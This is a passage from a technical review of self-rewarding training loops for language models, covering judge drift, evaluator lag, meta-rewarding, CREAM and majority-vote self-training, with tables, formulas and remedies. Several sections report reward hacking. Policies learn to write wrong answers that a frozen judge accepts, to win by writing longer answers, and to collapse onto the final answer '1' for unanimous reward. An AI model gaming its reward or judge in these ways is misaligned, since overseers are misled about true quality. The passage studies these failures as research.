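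Sarr calls this a fast collapse, by which the variety of the policy's outputs collapsed while true quality stalled but did not fall steeply. His earlier essay *The Path Forward* described several self-improvement methods for language models that stop gaining after three or four rounds. He suggests that the toy setup stalls sooner because entropy can run out almost at once in such a small output space. Trying a larger space would test that explanation, but he tried only one size.

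The late rise in perceived quality has a likely source. Between two iterations, perceived quality changes by

$$\sum_y\big[\pi_{t+1}(y)-\pi_t(y)\big]J_t(y)+\sum_y\pi_{t+1}(y)\big[J_{t+1}(y)-J_t(y)\big]$$

The first sum is the gain from the policy shifting to sequences that the old judge already scored higher. The second is the gain from the judge raising its scores for what the policy now writes. Once the policy is nearly deterministic and its true quality is flat, it has probably stopped changing, so the first sum is close to zero. The remaining rise must then come from the judge. Sarr doesn't report this split, although he could calculate it exactly with his set-up.

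Higher scores alone need not be harmful, because adding the same amount to every score would not change which behaviour training favours. Such a shift would leave the Spearman correlation unchanged, but the correlation fell, so the judge's ranking had also become worse.

### Six changes to the loop

*The Path Forward* had already proposed slower judge updates, fixed anchors, several judges at once, periodic resets and outside checks. Sarr then tested versions of these ideas:

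| Condition | Mean true quality | Mean judge alignment | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 | 0% |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 | 3% |
| One judge update per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 | 51% |
| The same, with a small labelled correction set | 1.977 | 0.715 | 62% |
| Ensemble of judges | 1.747 | 0.480 | 25% |
| Periodic reset of the judge | 1.770 | 0.718 | 28% |
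| Oracle anchor | 2.214 | 0.993 | 100% |

The last column divides each condition's gain over the baseline by the oracle's gain of 0.620. The oracle condition keeps correcting the judge towards $q^*$ during training. Sarr treats it as an upper bound, because nobody has access to $q^*$ in practice. The oracle's gain shows that better outputs existed and that this policy could learn to write them.

Slower updates were the most effective single change that did not need the true quality function during training. Entropy also stayed above zero for much longer than in the baseline. Sarr attributes this to the policy having more time to search before the judge drifted.

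The correction set is a small, uniformly drawn sample of outputs with their true labels. The best version used 5%, or about 205 sequences if the percentage refers to the whole output space. Sarr compares it to meta-rewarding, which trains a language model's judging skill as well as its answers, but here the labels come from $q^*$, so the correction set anchors the judge to the true labels. He found that the correction set helped mainly when the judge also updated slowly.

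The ensemble rewarded the policy with the average score of several judges. This eliminated the one very poor result but did not raise the level the other seeds had reached. Resetting the judge towards its pretrained state helped some runs explore again and destabilised others. The reset judge's final alignment matches the frozen judge's to three decimal places, which suggests that the last measurement came just after a reset. If so, it is weak evidence of how far the judge drifted between resets.

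### Why an accurate frozen judge barely helped

The frozen judge's alignment stayed the same because its weights never changed. But a policy that fully maximises a fixed judge's score ends up writing only the sequence that the judge scores highest, so the policy's true quality depends on that one sequence. Alignment describes how well the judge ranks all 4,096 sequences, and a judge can rank most of them well but still overrate the one it scores highest.

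If scores and true qualities followed a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.718 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.73. The best of 4,096 sequences would then be about 3.6 standard deviations above average in true quality, while the sequence the judge scored highest would be only about 2.7 above. By this rough estimate, the policy would miss about a quarter of the possible gain even without any drift.

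By the same calculation, a judge with the baseline's final alignment of 0.449 would choose a sequence only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Yet the baseline and frozen conditions ended with almost the same true quality, probably because the baseline policy settled by the first iteration and so did most of its learning from a judge that had trained on few of its outputs. Later drift made the judge's ranking worse, but by then the policy had stopped changing.

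A fixed judge has the same weakness when the policy is a language model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts, using school mathematics problems and an answer format that suppressed reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, the study froze the starting judge and gave it wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Since the judge was frozen, the policy must have learned to write wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept. Replacing the judge's verdict with an exact-match check removed the inflation and raised accuracy by about 0.03.

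It is harder to explain why a slowly updated judge did better than a frozen one. Its final alignment was lower, 0.674 against 0.718, so its overall ranking had not improved. It may have become more accurate about the sequences the policy was writing and less accurate about the rest. Alternatively, each update may have changed which sequence the judge scored highest, just enough to keep the policy searching. Measuring alignment only on sequences the policy was likely to write would help to separate these explanations, but this was not one of the four measurements.

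### How much of the gain is due to lag

Sarr's slower schedule updates the judge only after every tenth policy update, which makes the judge lag further behind and also gives it a tenth as many updates. The benefit in Sarr's experiment could therefore come from the lag, from the smaller amount of judge training, or from both. A longer interval between hard refreshes changes only the lag, because each refresh still copies the policy completely. Giving the judge ten updates in a row after every tenth policy update would keep the total equal and isolate the effect of the delay, but the post doesn't report this test.

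The results also don't show which interval is best. Sarr tried updating the judge every 2, 5 and 10 policy updates, and 10 did best. Since never updating gave only 1.610, the best interval is probably finite, but it could be longer than 10. With the correction set, he also tried an interval of 200, and 10 was again best.

Reporting the best of several settings makes each remedy look somewhat better than it is. The slower schedule was the best of three, and the ensemble and the reset were each the better of two. Sarr chose among schedules, and between correction sets of 5% and 10%, using results that include true quality. An engineer without access to $q^*$ could not choose this way. Perceived quality would be a poor substitute because it rose even in the stalled baseline.

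The post graphs the variation between seeds but gives no figures for it, so the means allow only a rough estimate. If the ensemble's 1.747 is the level that four baseline seeds reached, the fifth must have ended near 0.98, and the standard error of the baseline mean is about 0.15. With that much noise, the best of three equally good settings would beat their common average by about 0.13 through luck. The slower schedule's gain was 0.318. Avoiding one bad seed would account for about half of that, but the schedule's mean of 1.912 is above the level of the four good seeds, so some of its runs must have gone higher. It is therefore plausible that the slower schedule helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

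### What the judge learns from the policy's outputs

The post also omits the judge's training loss and the source of its labels, so readers would have to look for both in the code Sarr released with it. The labels matter because a judge trained on its own verdicts can reinforce its mistakes. *J-Zero (2026)*, a method that retrains a language-model judge on the policy's latest outputs, therefore requires labels that do not depend on the judge's signals. The drift of Sarr's judge would be much less surprising if it learned from its own scores than if its labels came from an independent source.

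Even correct labels may not be enough. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied a reward model that retrains on the policy's outputs with labels from the true utility. They derive the term that ordinary policy training leaves out, which is the effect of today's outputs on the next reward model. For a reward $r(y)$ and true utility $U(y)$, a simplified version is

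$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The term penalises an overrated output, and the penalty grows with how strongly the output's reward responds to a change in the weights. It gives underrated outputs a bonus.

They tested this on a problem where the policy chooses ten numbers and the true utility has a single peak. The reward model trained on a sliding buffer of only 50 samples. Under ordinary training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, but adding the correction brought it to the peak. In further tests, the failure was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility. Unlike the buffer, Sarr's correction set has labels covering the whole output space, so it can expose errors in places that the policy no longer visits.

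Gauthier and colleagues also replaced the unknown error with the change in the reward model's predictions between two successive versions. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, this method won 54.6% of non-tied comparisons against ordinary training, and the method with access to the labelling model's preferences won 63.2%. The substitute relies on good labels. If a judge learns from its own verdicts, a rising score may be drift, and adding a bonus for the rise would make the drift worse.

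Unlike Sarr's judge, a copied evaluator shares weights with the policy. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained one set of weights both to write programs and to compare and repair them. Unit tests supplied the reward, so the evaluator could not drift. Even so, between the first and sixth iterations the training pass rate rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, while the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. At iteration 5, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 34 times that of a model trained only to write programs. The experiment used one seed, and the extra training weighted repair twenty times as heavily as comparison, so the results are weak evidence about judging in particular.

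## Self-rewarding language models with one new judge per round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University had a language model grade its own answers, trained it on the grades, and used the trained model as the next grader. They wanted to avoid the limits of a frozen reward model, which cannot improve along with the model being trained. If the same weights both write and grade, training that improves the answers might also improve the grading.

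### How a round works

The method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer in each pair labelled. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a frozen reference model, and uses no separate reward model.

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the grades that agreed with the human order. The fine-tuned model, $M_1$, started the loop. Round $t$ has four steps:

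1. A fixed model writes new prompts, and $M_t$ writes four answers to each.
2. $M_t$ grades each answer out of five. Its prompt lists the criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It grades each answer three times, and the program averages the grades.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair, unless the averages are equal.
4. DPO trains $M_t$ on the pairs. The result, $M_{t+1}$, writes and grades the answers in the next round.

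The evaluator is therefore frozen within each round and gets a hard refresh between rounds. The first round had 3,964 pairs and the second had 6,942. At 16 pairs per gradient step, one pass through the data takes about 248 steps in the first round and 434 in the second.

Despite this long interval, the evaluator lag is zero at the moment of grading, because $M_t$ grades only its own answers, before the round's training begins. As DPO changes the policy, the answers and their labels both become outdated. The policy can still learn which features earn high grades, but it doesn't keep receiving the frozen judge's grades on new answers, as it would if the program graded fresh answers at every step.

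The experiment also contains only one refresh that could affect training. $M_1$ graded the answers used to train $M_2$, and $M_2$ graded those used to train $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues measured how well $M_3$ judges but did not train a model on its grades. Claude 2, a model from outside the loop, compared saved versions of the policy every 200 steps to decide when training should stop.

### Whether the judge improved

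Yuan and colleagues tested each judge on answers that people had ranked and that the models had not trained on:

| Measure | Before grading examples | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole rankings that match exactly | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers graded 5 that people ranked best | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
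| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

Most of the gain in pairwise accuracy came from the human-checked grading examples, before the loop started. The two self-rewarding rounds added 3.0 points, although their training pairs contained no grading tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade.

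The test set had only 541 examples, with an average of 2.85 ranked answers per instruction. If each example is one answer, there were about 190 instructions and roughly 500 pairs, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of nearly two points. A small real improvement is plausible, and there is no sign that the refresh made the judge worse. But people wrote the test answers, so the test could miss a growing bias in the judge toward the policy's own style.

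The policy's results were mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests, GPT-4 rated the model's answers above those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.94% of the time for $M_1$, 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$. The researchers found the same trend in their own blind comparisons of answers to 50 instructions. Over the same rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and scores on several tests with answer keys fell. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.27% to 57.70%, and the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 57.51% to 53.13%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to training prompts that had little to do with these tests. They leave open whether the loop allows reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing the task well.

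### Training the judging role

The original loop trains the model to write better answers, and any gain in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives the same model a third role, the meta-judge. The model grades each answer eleven times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the meta-judge compares the written judgments two at a time, in both orders to offset any preference for the one it reads first. The wins and losses determine Elo ratings, as used in chess, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgments become a preference pair. DPO then trains the model on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of answers.

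The method also corrects for length. The program chooses the shortest answer among those with grades close to the highest, and rejects the longest among those with grades close to the lowest. The meta-judge favoured long judgments too, so the program removes pairs in which the preferred judgment is too long.

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave the ordinary self-rewarding loop the same length correction. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the grader's preference for longer answers:

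| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.47% | 25.47% | 0 |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 2.28 |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 3.95 |

The loop trained the judging role only in the first two rounds. Meta-rewarding's advantage nearly vanished in round 3 and then peaked in round 4, which would be unexpected if better judging caused all of it. The final result favours meta-rewarding, but the advantage varied too much between rounds to show how much judge training contributed. The meta-judge has the same weights as the judge and can share its mistakes, so it is not an independent check.

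### Chosen and rejected answers become alike

The ordinary loop gained only 0.62 points in its fourth round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the gain was small because the chosen and rejected answers had become more alike. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, and its answers become less varied. This explanation does not depend on the judge getting worse.

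GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in the training, graded the chosen and rejected answers in each of four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size, while Llama's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

The effect on training follows from the gradient of DPO. Let $y_w$ be the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO computes the margin

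$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

and minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The gradient of this loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is always between 0 and 1. At the start of a round the policy equals the reference, so $m=0$ and the factor is one half for every pair, regardless of contrast. Any weakening at that point must therefore come from the term in square brackets.

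The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected answer more likely. If the two answers begin with the same fifty tokens, for example, those tokens contribute equally to both directions and cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues extend this to answers that differ in wording but have similar meanings. They represent the answers by internal vectors $h_w$ and $h_l$ and prove that

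$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big\|\le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

As the vectors approach each other, the right-hand side goes to zero and the gradient shrinks, provided that $C$ does not grow to compensate. The proof shows that $C$ is finite for each pair, but not that a single bound holds across all rounds. It also assumes that each text corresponds to exactly one internal vector and that the gradient varies smoothly with that vector. The argument makes shrinking gradients plausible, but how much they shrink in practice has to be measured. A smaller gradient also need not mean a smaller step, because Adam and similar widely used optimisers rescale gradients. The greater problem may be that random differences between answers obscure the useful ones.

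A smaller gap also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose that the judge's grades contain random error, and that it ranks a pair correctly 98% of the time. If the true gap shrinks to a ninth and the error stays the same size, the judge will be right only about 59% of the time. (This assumes normally distributed errors and is an illustration, since the experiment did not measure this rate.)

Improvement slowed in the runs by Wang, Wang and colleagues, though they describe the outcome as a collapse of training. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73% before the loop to 13.29%, 17.00%, 17.54% and 19.92% over the four rounds. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the score peaked at 9.4 in the third round and fell to 8.8 in the fourth.

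### Taking answers from an earlier and a later model

The remedy widens the contrast by using answers from different stages of training. In each round, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all fourteen. The chosen answer is the highest-graded of the current model's seven. The rejected answer is the lowest-graded of all fourteen, which will often come from the initial model.

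DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, one step ahead of the current one. The temporary model writes seven more answers, again graded by the current model, and its best answer replaces the chosen one if it scores higher. The program then returns to the current model and trains it on the revised pairs. Each round needs two training runs, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the last round:

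| Starting model | Before the loop | Self-rewarding | Earlier and later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99% | 3.37% | 3.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73% | 19.92% | 27.94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96% | 35.57% | 38.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45% | 21.53% | 34.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72% | 25.48% | 30.58% |

The benefit is large for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and smaller for the smallest and largest models. Llama-3.1-8B also improved on tests with answer keys, but by less. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 53.0% before the loop, 55.0% after ordinary self-rewarding and 56.3% with the remedy.

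Most of the improvement comes from the initial model's answers. Without the temporary model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama still reached 25.73% after four rounds, keeping about 70% of the full method's advantage. The initial model's answers are fixed, so later training cannot improve them, but they are a weak anchor because they don't show which answers are correct and the current model still assigns the grades.

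The temporary model introduces some evaluator lag, because a judge from the start of the round grades answers from a policy that has trained further. The study does not separate the effect of this lag from the benefit of having better answers to choose from.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, an existing judge model that stayed fixed throughout, which helps separate the policy's part in the problem from the judge's. With the 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J, ordinary self-rewarding ended at a length-controlled win rate of 20.95%, close to the 19.92% with a refreshed self-judge. The remedy raised the win rate without length control from 22.36% to 28.57%. The loop therefore did not need a refreshed judge to improve, and the remedy does not work only by correcting the effects of a refresh.

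Results were less favourable with the 13-billion-parameter Auto-J. Between the remedy's first and second rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%. This suggests that the policy gained by writing longer answers, even though the judge never changed.

### Trusting labels less when successive judges disagree

In *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), the current judge and the previous round's judge rank the same five answers to each prompt. If the rankings differ, at least one is wrong or the answers are too similar to rank, so the policy should learn less from the labels.

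The judge in this experiment doesn't write grades. The researchers found that models with about 7 billion parameters graded poorly when prompted, so they scored an answer $y$ by how much more probable it had become since the initial model:

$$r_t(y)=\log\pi_t(y)-\log\pi_0(y)$$

DPO training raises this score for a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. Training the policy therefore directly changes how the next judge scores answers, without relying on a separate grading skill.

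For each prompt, the program computes Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of answer pairs that the two judges order the same way minus the share that they order differently. It then sets $C=(\tau+1)/2$, averaged over all prompts, so $C$ is the overall share of pairs on which the judges agree. DPO trains on the original labels with weight $C$ and on reversed labels with weight $1-C$. Combining the two gradients gives

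$$-\beta\,\big(C-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

At the start of a round, when $\sigma(m)=1/2$, this is $\tau$ times the ordinary gradient, with $\tau$ averaged over the prompts. The push towards the chosen answer stops when $\sigma(m)$ reaches $C$, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening the margin. With $C=0.73$, for example, the margin settles at about 1.0. Every pair in a round shares the same $C$, so when the judge has changed a lot, the method weakens the update for all pairs, not only the doubtful ones.

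In the ordinary loop with Llama-3, successive judges ranked answers very differently. The average $\tau$ between them was −0.22 after the first round and −0.08 after the second, slightly below the zero expected from unrelated rankings. With the consistency weighting, the values were 0.46 and 0.84. The paper also reports Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.50 for the ordinary loop, but without ties, rankings of five answers with an average $\tau$ of −0.22 cannot have an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. The numbers fit if the Spearman column uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 means no relationship.

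Five tests with answer keys show what happened to true performance. The table gives the average accuracy, starting from the model that entered the loop:

| Training method | Llama-3: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-2: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Penalty on large changes | 80.24% | 81.03% | 81.81% | 49.35% | 48.40% | 48.08% |
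| Consistency weighting | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Outside reward model | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

The ordinary Llama-2 run collapsed, losing almost eight points in the round after the refresh, with the largest losses on science questions. Wang, He and colleagues prove that the loop's training loss converges if each round minimises it fully, but that loss depends on the model's own labels, so the model's answers can get worse even as the loss falls.

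Consistency weighting prevented the collapse, but a simpler penalty on large changes in the relative probabilities of the two answers achieved most of the same effect. The penalty brought Llama-2 to 48.08%, recovering 8.0 points compared with 10.4 for consistency weighting. Limiting the size of the update may therefore matter more than measuring the judges' agreement, although agreement appears to have contributed more for Llama-3.

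The method also depends on the previous judge being a useful comparison for the current one. Replacing the previous judge with an outside reward model raised Llama-2's first-round average from 48.83% to 50.16% but hardly changed Llama-3's. Two successive judges from the same weak model may agree because they share a bias.

### A gap that opens without a refresh

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) found that a self-judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions, and its judge accepts or rejects each answer. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question.

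The study checks the results with what it calls a hidden-anchor audit. On separate test questions, a program compares the policy's final answers with the known solutions. The solutions never appear in a prompt and never influence training, so neither the policy nor the judge can adapt to them. The table shows averages over three runs of each Qwen3 model on 128 test questions:

| Policy and judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Judge's pass rate after | Gap after |
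|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points |
| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points |

A larger model did not solve the problem, although accuracy was low at every size, partly because the answer format suppressed reasoning. In the three Gemma-3-12B runs where the judge's pass rate rose, the gap grew from 41 points to 56–63 points, and the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the other two runs, the gap did not grow and at most 23% of answers were cut off.

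Several results are evidence against refreshing the judge as the cause, even though this loop resembles Yuan and colleagues' method. As the previous section described, the frozen starting judge accepted many more of the trained policy's wrong answers than of the untrained policy's. In the Gemma experiment, the audit compares iteration 0 with iteration 1. All five runs have the same accuracy at iteration 0, which suggests that iteration 0 is the untrained model. If so, only the starting judge's labels could have shaped the policy at iteration 1, before any refresh had an effect.

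Training a Qwen policy with a judge from the Llama family also produced a gap, of about 40 points. The effect appeared without any training too. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs per problem and then, as judge, selected the best. Compared with taking a single program, selection raised the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap therefore comes from judging whether an answer looks right, and more selection or training towards the judge's approval widens it. A refresh may widen it further, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

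Agreement between judges offers limited protection against such errors. In one run, judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers. A check like the one in *CREAM*, which compares two versions of the same model, could miss these errors.

Changing how the judge works was more effective. After training, a 4-billion-parameter judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in its prompt. The experimenters then used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the reward depended on whether their answers matched. Across three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit, but the policy's accuracy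 stayed roughly flat.

Having the judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. The 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of the school mathematics questions on its own, far more than the policy did in its restricted format. On the programming problems, writing a solution first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points. It increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of that judge's solutions were wrong.

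## Majority-vote rewards from the current model and from a slower copy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that a judge is harder to fool when it solves a problem itself and compares results than when it grades what the policy wrote. Majority voting applies the same idea with many solutions instead of one. The most common final answer becomes the label, and a program gives each of the policy's answers a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. Persuasive wording doesn't raise the reward, because the program compares only final answers.

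In 2025, researchers trained policies on majority votes from the current policy, from a slowly updated copy of it, and from a mixture of the two. None of these rewards contains an anchor, so the experiments are a good test of the effect of lag without one.

### How a vote becomes a gradient step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. It samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and gives answer $i$ the advantage

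$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The optimiser makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and it usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model.

When the label is the majority vote of the same group of answers, the advantages depend only on $p$, the share of answers that match the label. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a matching answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and any other answer gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If 24 of 32 answers agree, each gets about +0.58 and the other eight get −1.73 each. If all 32 agree, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update.

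Labels with little support can still have a large effect. Suppose that five of 32 answers to a hard question are "1" and the other 27 all differ. The label is then "1", and each of the five matching answers gets an advantage of +2.32. The total push towards the label from these answers is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that match the label. Here it is 73% of the push that an even split would produce. A related algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its total push is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which gives 53% of the push from an even split.

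### Training on the policy's own votes

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) tests the version without lag, called self-rewarded training (SRT). At each step, the policy generates 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and the most common answer to each problem becomes its label. The policy is then updated once with RLOO. Because the same answers are used for voting and training, each answer counts toward the label used to grade it.

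They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on each of three sets of problems: 12,000 competition problems from MATH, 919 problems from the 1983 to 2023 AIME contests, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection taken mainly from a competition-training website. They tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and on problems from AMC, another American contest. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's average accuracy, whichever set it trained on. With MATH and the older AIME problems, it matched the peak accuracy of training with the same algorithm on correct answers. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually achieved.

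The DAPO run then collapsed. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and fell, while the reward suddenly rose and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model increased sharply. After 1,200 steps, the policy gave the final answer "1" to every problem, with some incoherent text around it. When all the answers to a question are the same, the vote is unanimous and the reward is perfect.

At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy began to fall during the first pass, before the policy could have memorised labels from repeated problems. The MATH run also collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues continued it beyond two passes, or about 1,500 steps. The AIME run did not collapse, but its ten passes took only about 570 steps, so it may have ended too early. With a different model, Qwen3-14B-Base, SRT again collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and had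 mixed results on AIME.

### Why the most likely answer wins

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the weakness of the majority-vote reward as a proposition. If $y^*$ is the policy's most likely answer to a question, gradient ascent on this reward drives the probability of $y^*$ towards 1, whether or not $y^*$ is correct.

A simplified case shows why. Give every possible answer to one question its own raw score, and turn the scores into probabilities $p(y)$ with a softmax, the usual output function of a language model. Assume that there are enough votes for the label always to be $y^*$, and write $p^*$ for its probability. The gradient of the expected reward raises the score of $y^*$ at the rate $p^*(1-p^*)$ and lowers the score of every other answer at the rate $p^*p(y)$. The leading answer therefore stays in front, and its probability grows at the rate

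$$\frac{dp^*}{dt}=(p^*)^2\Big[(1-p^*)^2+\sum_{y\neq y^*}p(y)^2\Big]$$

which is positive until $p^*$ reaches 1. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct.

With a finite number of sampled answers, the less likely answer sometimes wins the vote. If a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and the correct one has 0.4, a majority vote over 32 answers picks the correct one about 9% of the time. The wrong answer wins most of the rest, so training still favours it on average. A KL penalty also makes little difference at the strength Shafayat and colleagues used, $\beta=0.001$. For a fixed label, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the starting odds of the rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which here is $e^{1000}$.

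Converging on the most likely answer can raise accuracy, although Zhang, Yao and colleagues use the proposition to explain why accuracy collapses. Suppose a policy's most likely answer is correct on 60% of questions, while a single attempt is correct only 50% of the time. If the policy learns to always give that most likely answer, its accuracy rises to 60% and stays there. This accounts well for the early gains of SRT, because the policy learns to produce in one attempt the answer that previously required a vote.

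Shafayat and colleagues observed this outcome when they applied SRT to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without their answers, and tested the policy on the same problems. The policy converged on a single answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. Once the answers agreed, the advantages were close to zero and training had almost no further effect.

### How one answer spreads to every question

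The proposition applies to one question at a time, but a language model uses the same weights for all questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new problems favours a simple rule that produces agreement on all of them, such as always answering "1". A policy whose answers match the majority 40% of the time earns an average reward of 0.4, and always giving the same answer would raise this to 1. On easier problems with 90% agreement, doing so would add only 0.1.

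Weakly supported labels could start the process. On problems that the policy cannot solve, its most common answer may be a simple guess such as 0 or 1. Training then makes that guess more likely, including on other problems, where it may win more votes. This is a conjecture, since the reported experiments don't show which problems first received the label "1".

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a policy that learned to give final answers that don't follow from its reasoning. The policy, which was trained on its own votes, was asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a nested fraction. It worked out the fraction as 109/33 and added the two numbers to get 142, which is correct, but then gave 0 as its final answer.

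If hard problems cause the collapse, removing them should help. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by the starting model's accuracy or by how often its answers agreed, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Training did not collapse on either subset during three passes, about as many steps as one pass through the whole set. The reward settled near 0.9, leaving little to gain from further agreement, and accuracy rose to about the level reached by training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on this subset. Collapse might still occur in a longer run.

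The sudden jump in KL divergence is a better warning of this failure than the reward, which also rises while the policy is improving. Counting the different labels in each batch would be a more direct check, since unrelated problems should not all get the same label. It needs no answer key, but it would miss a policy that converges on a different wrong answer to each problem.

### Stopping early, or fixing the labels

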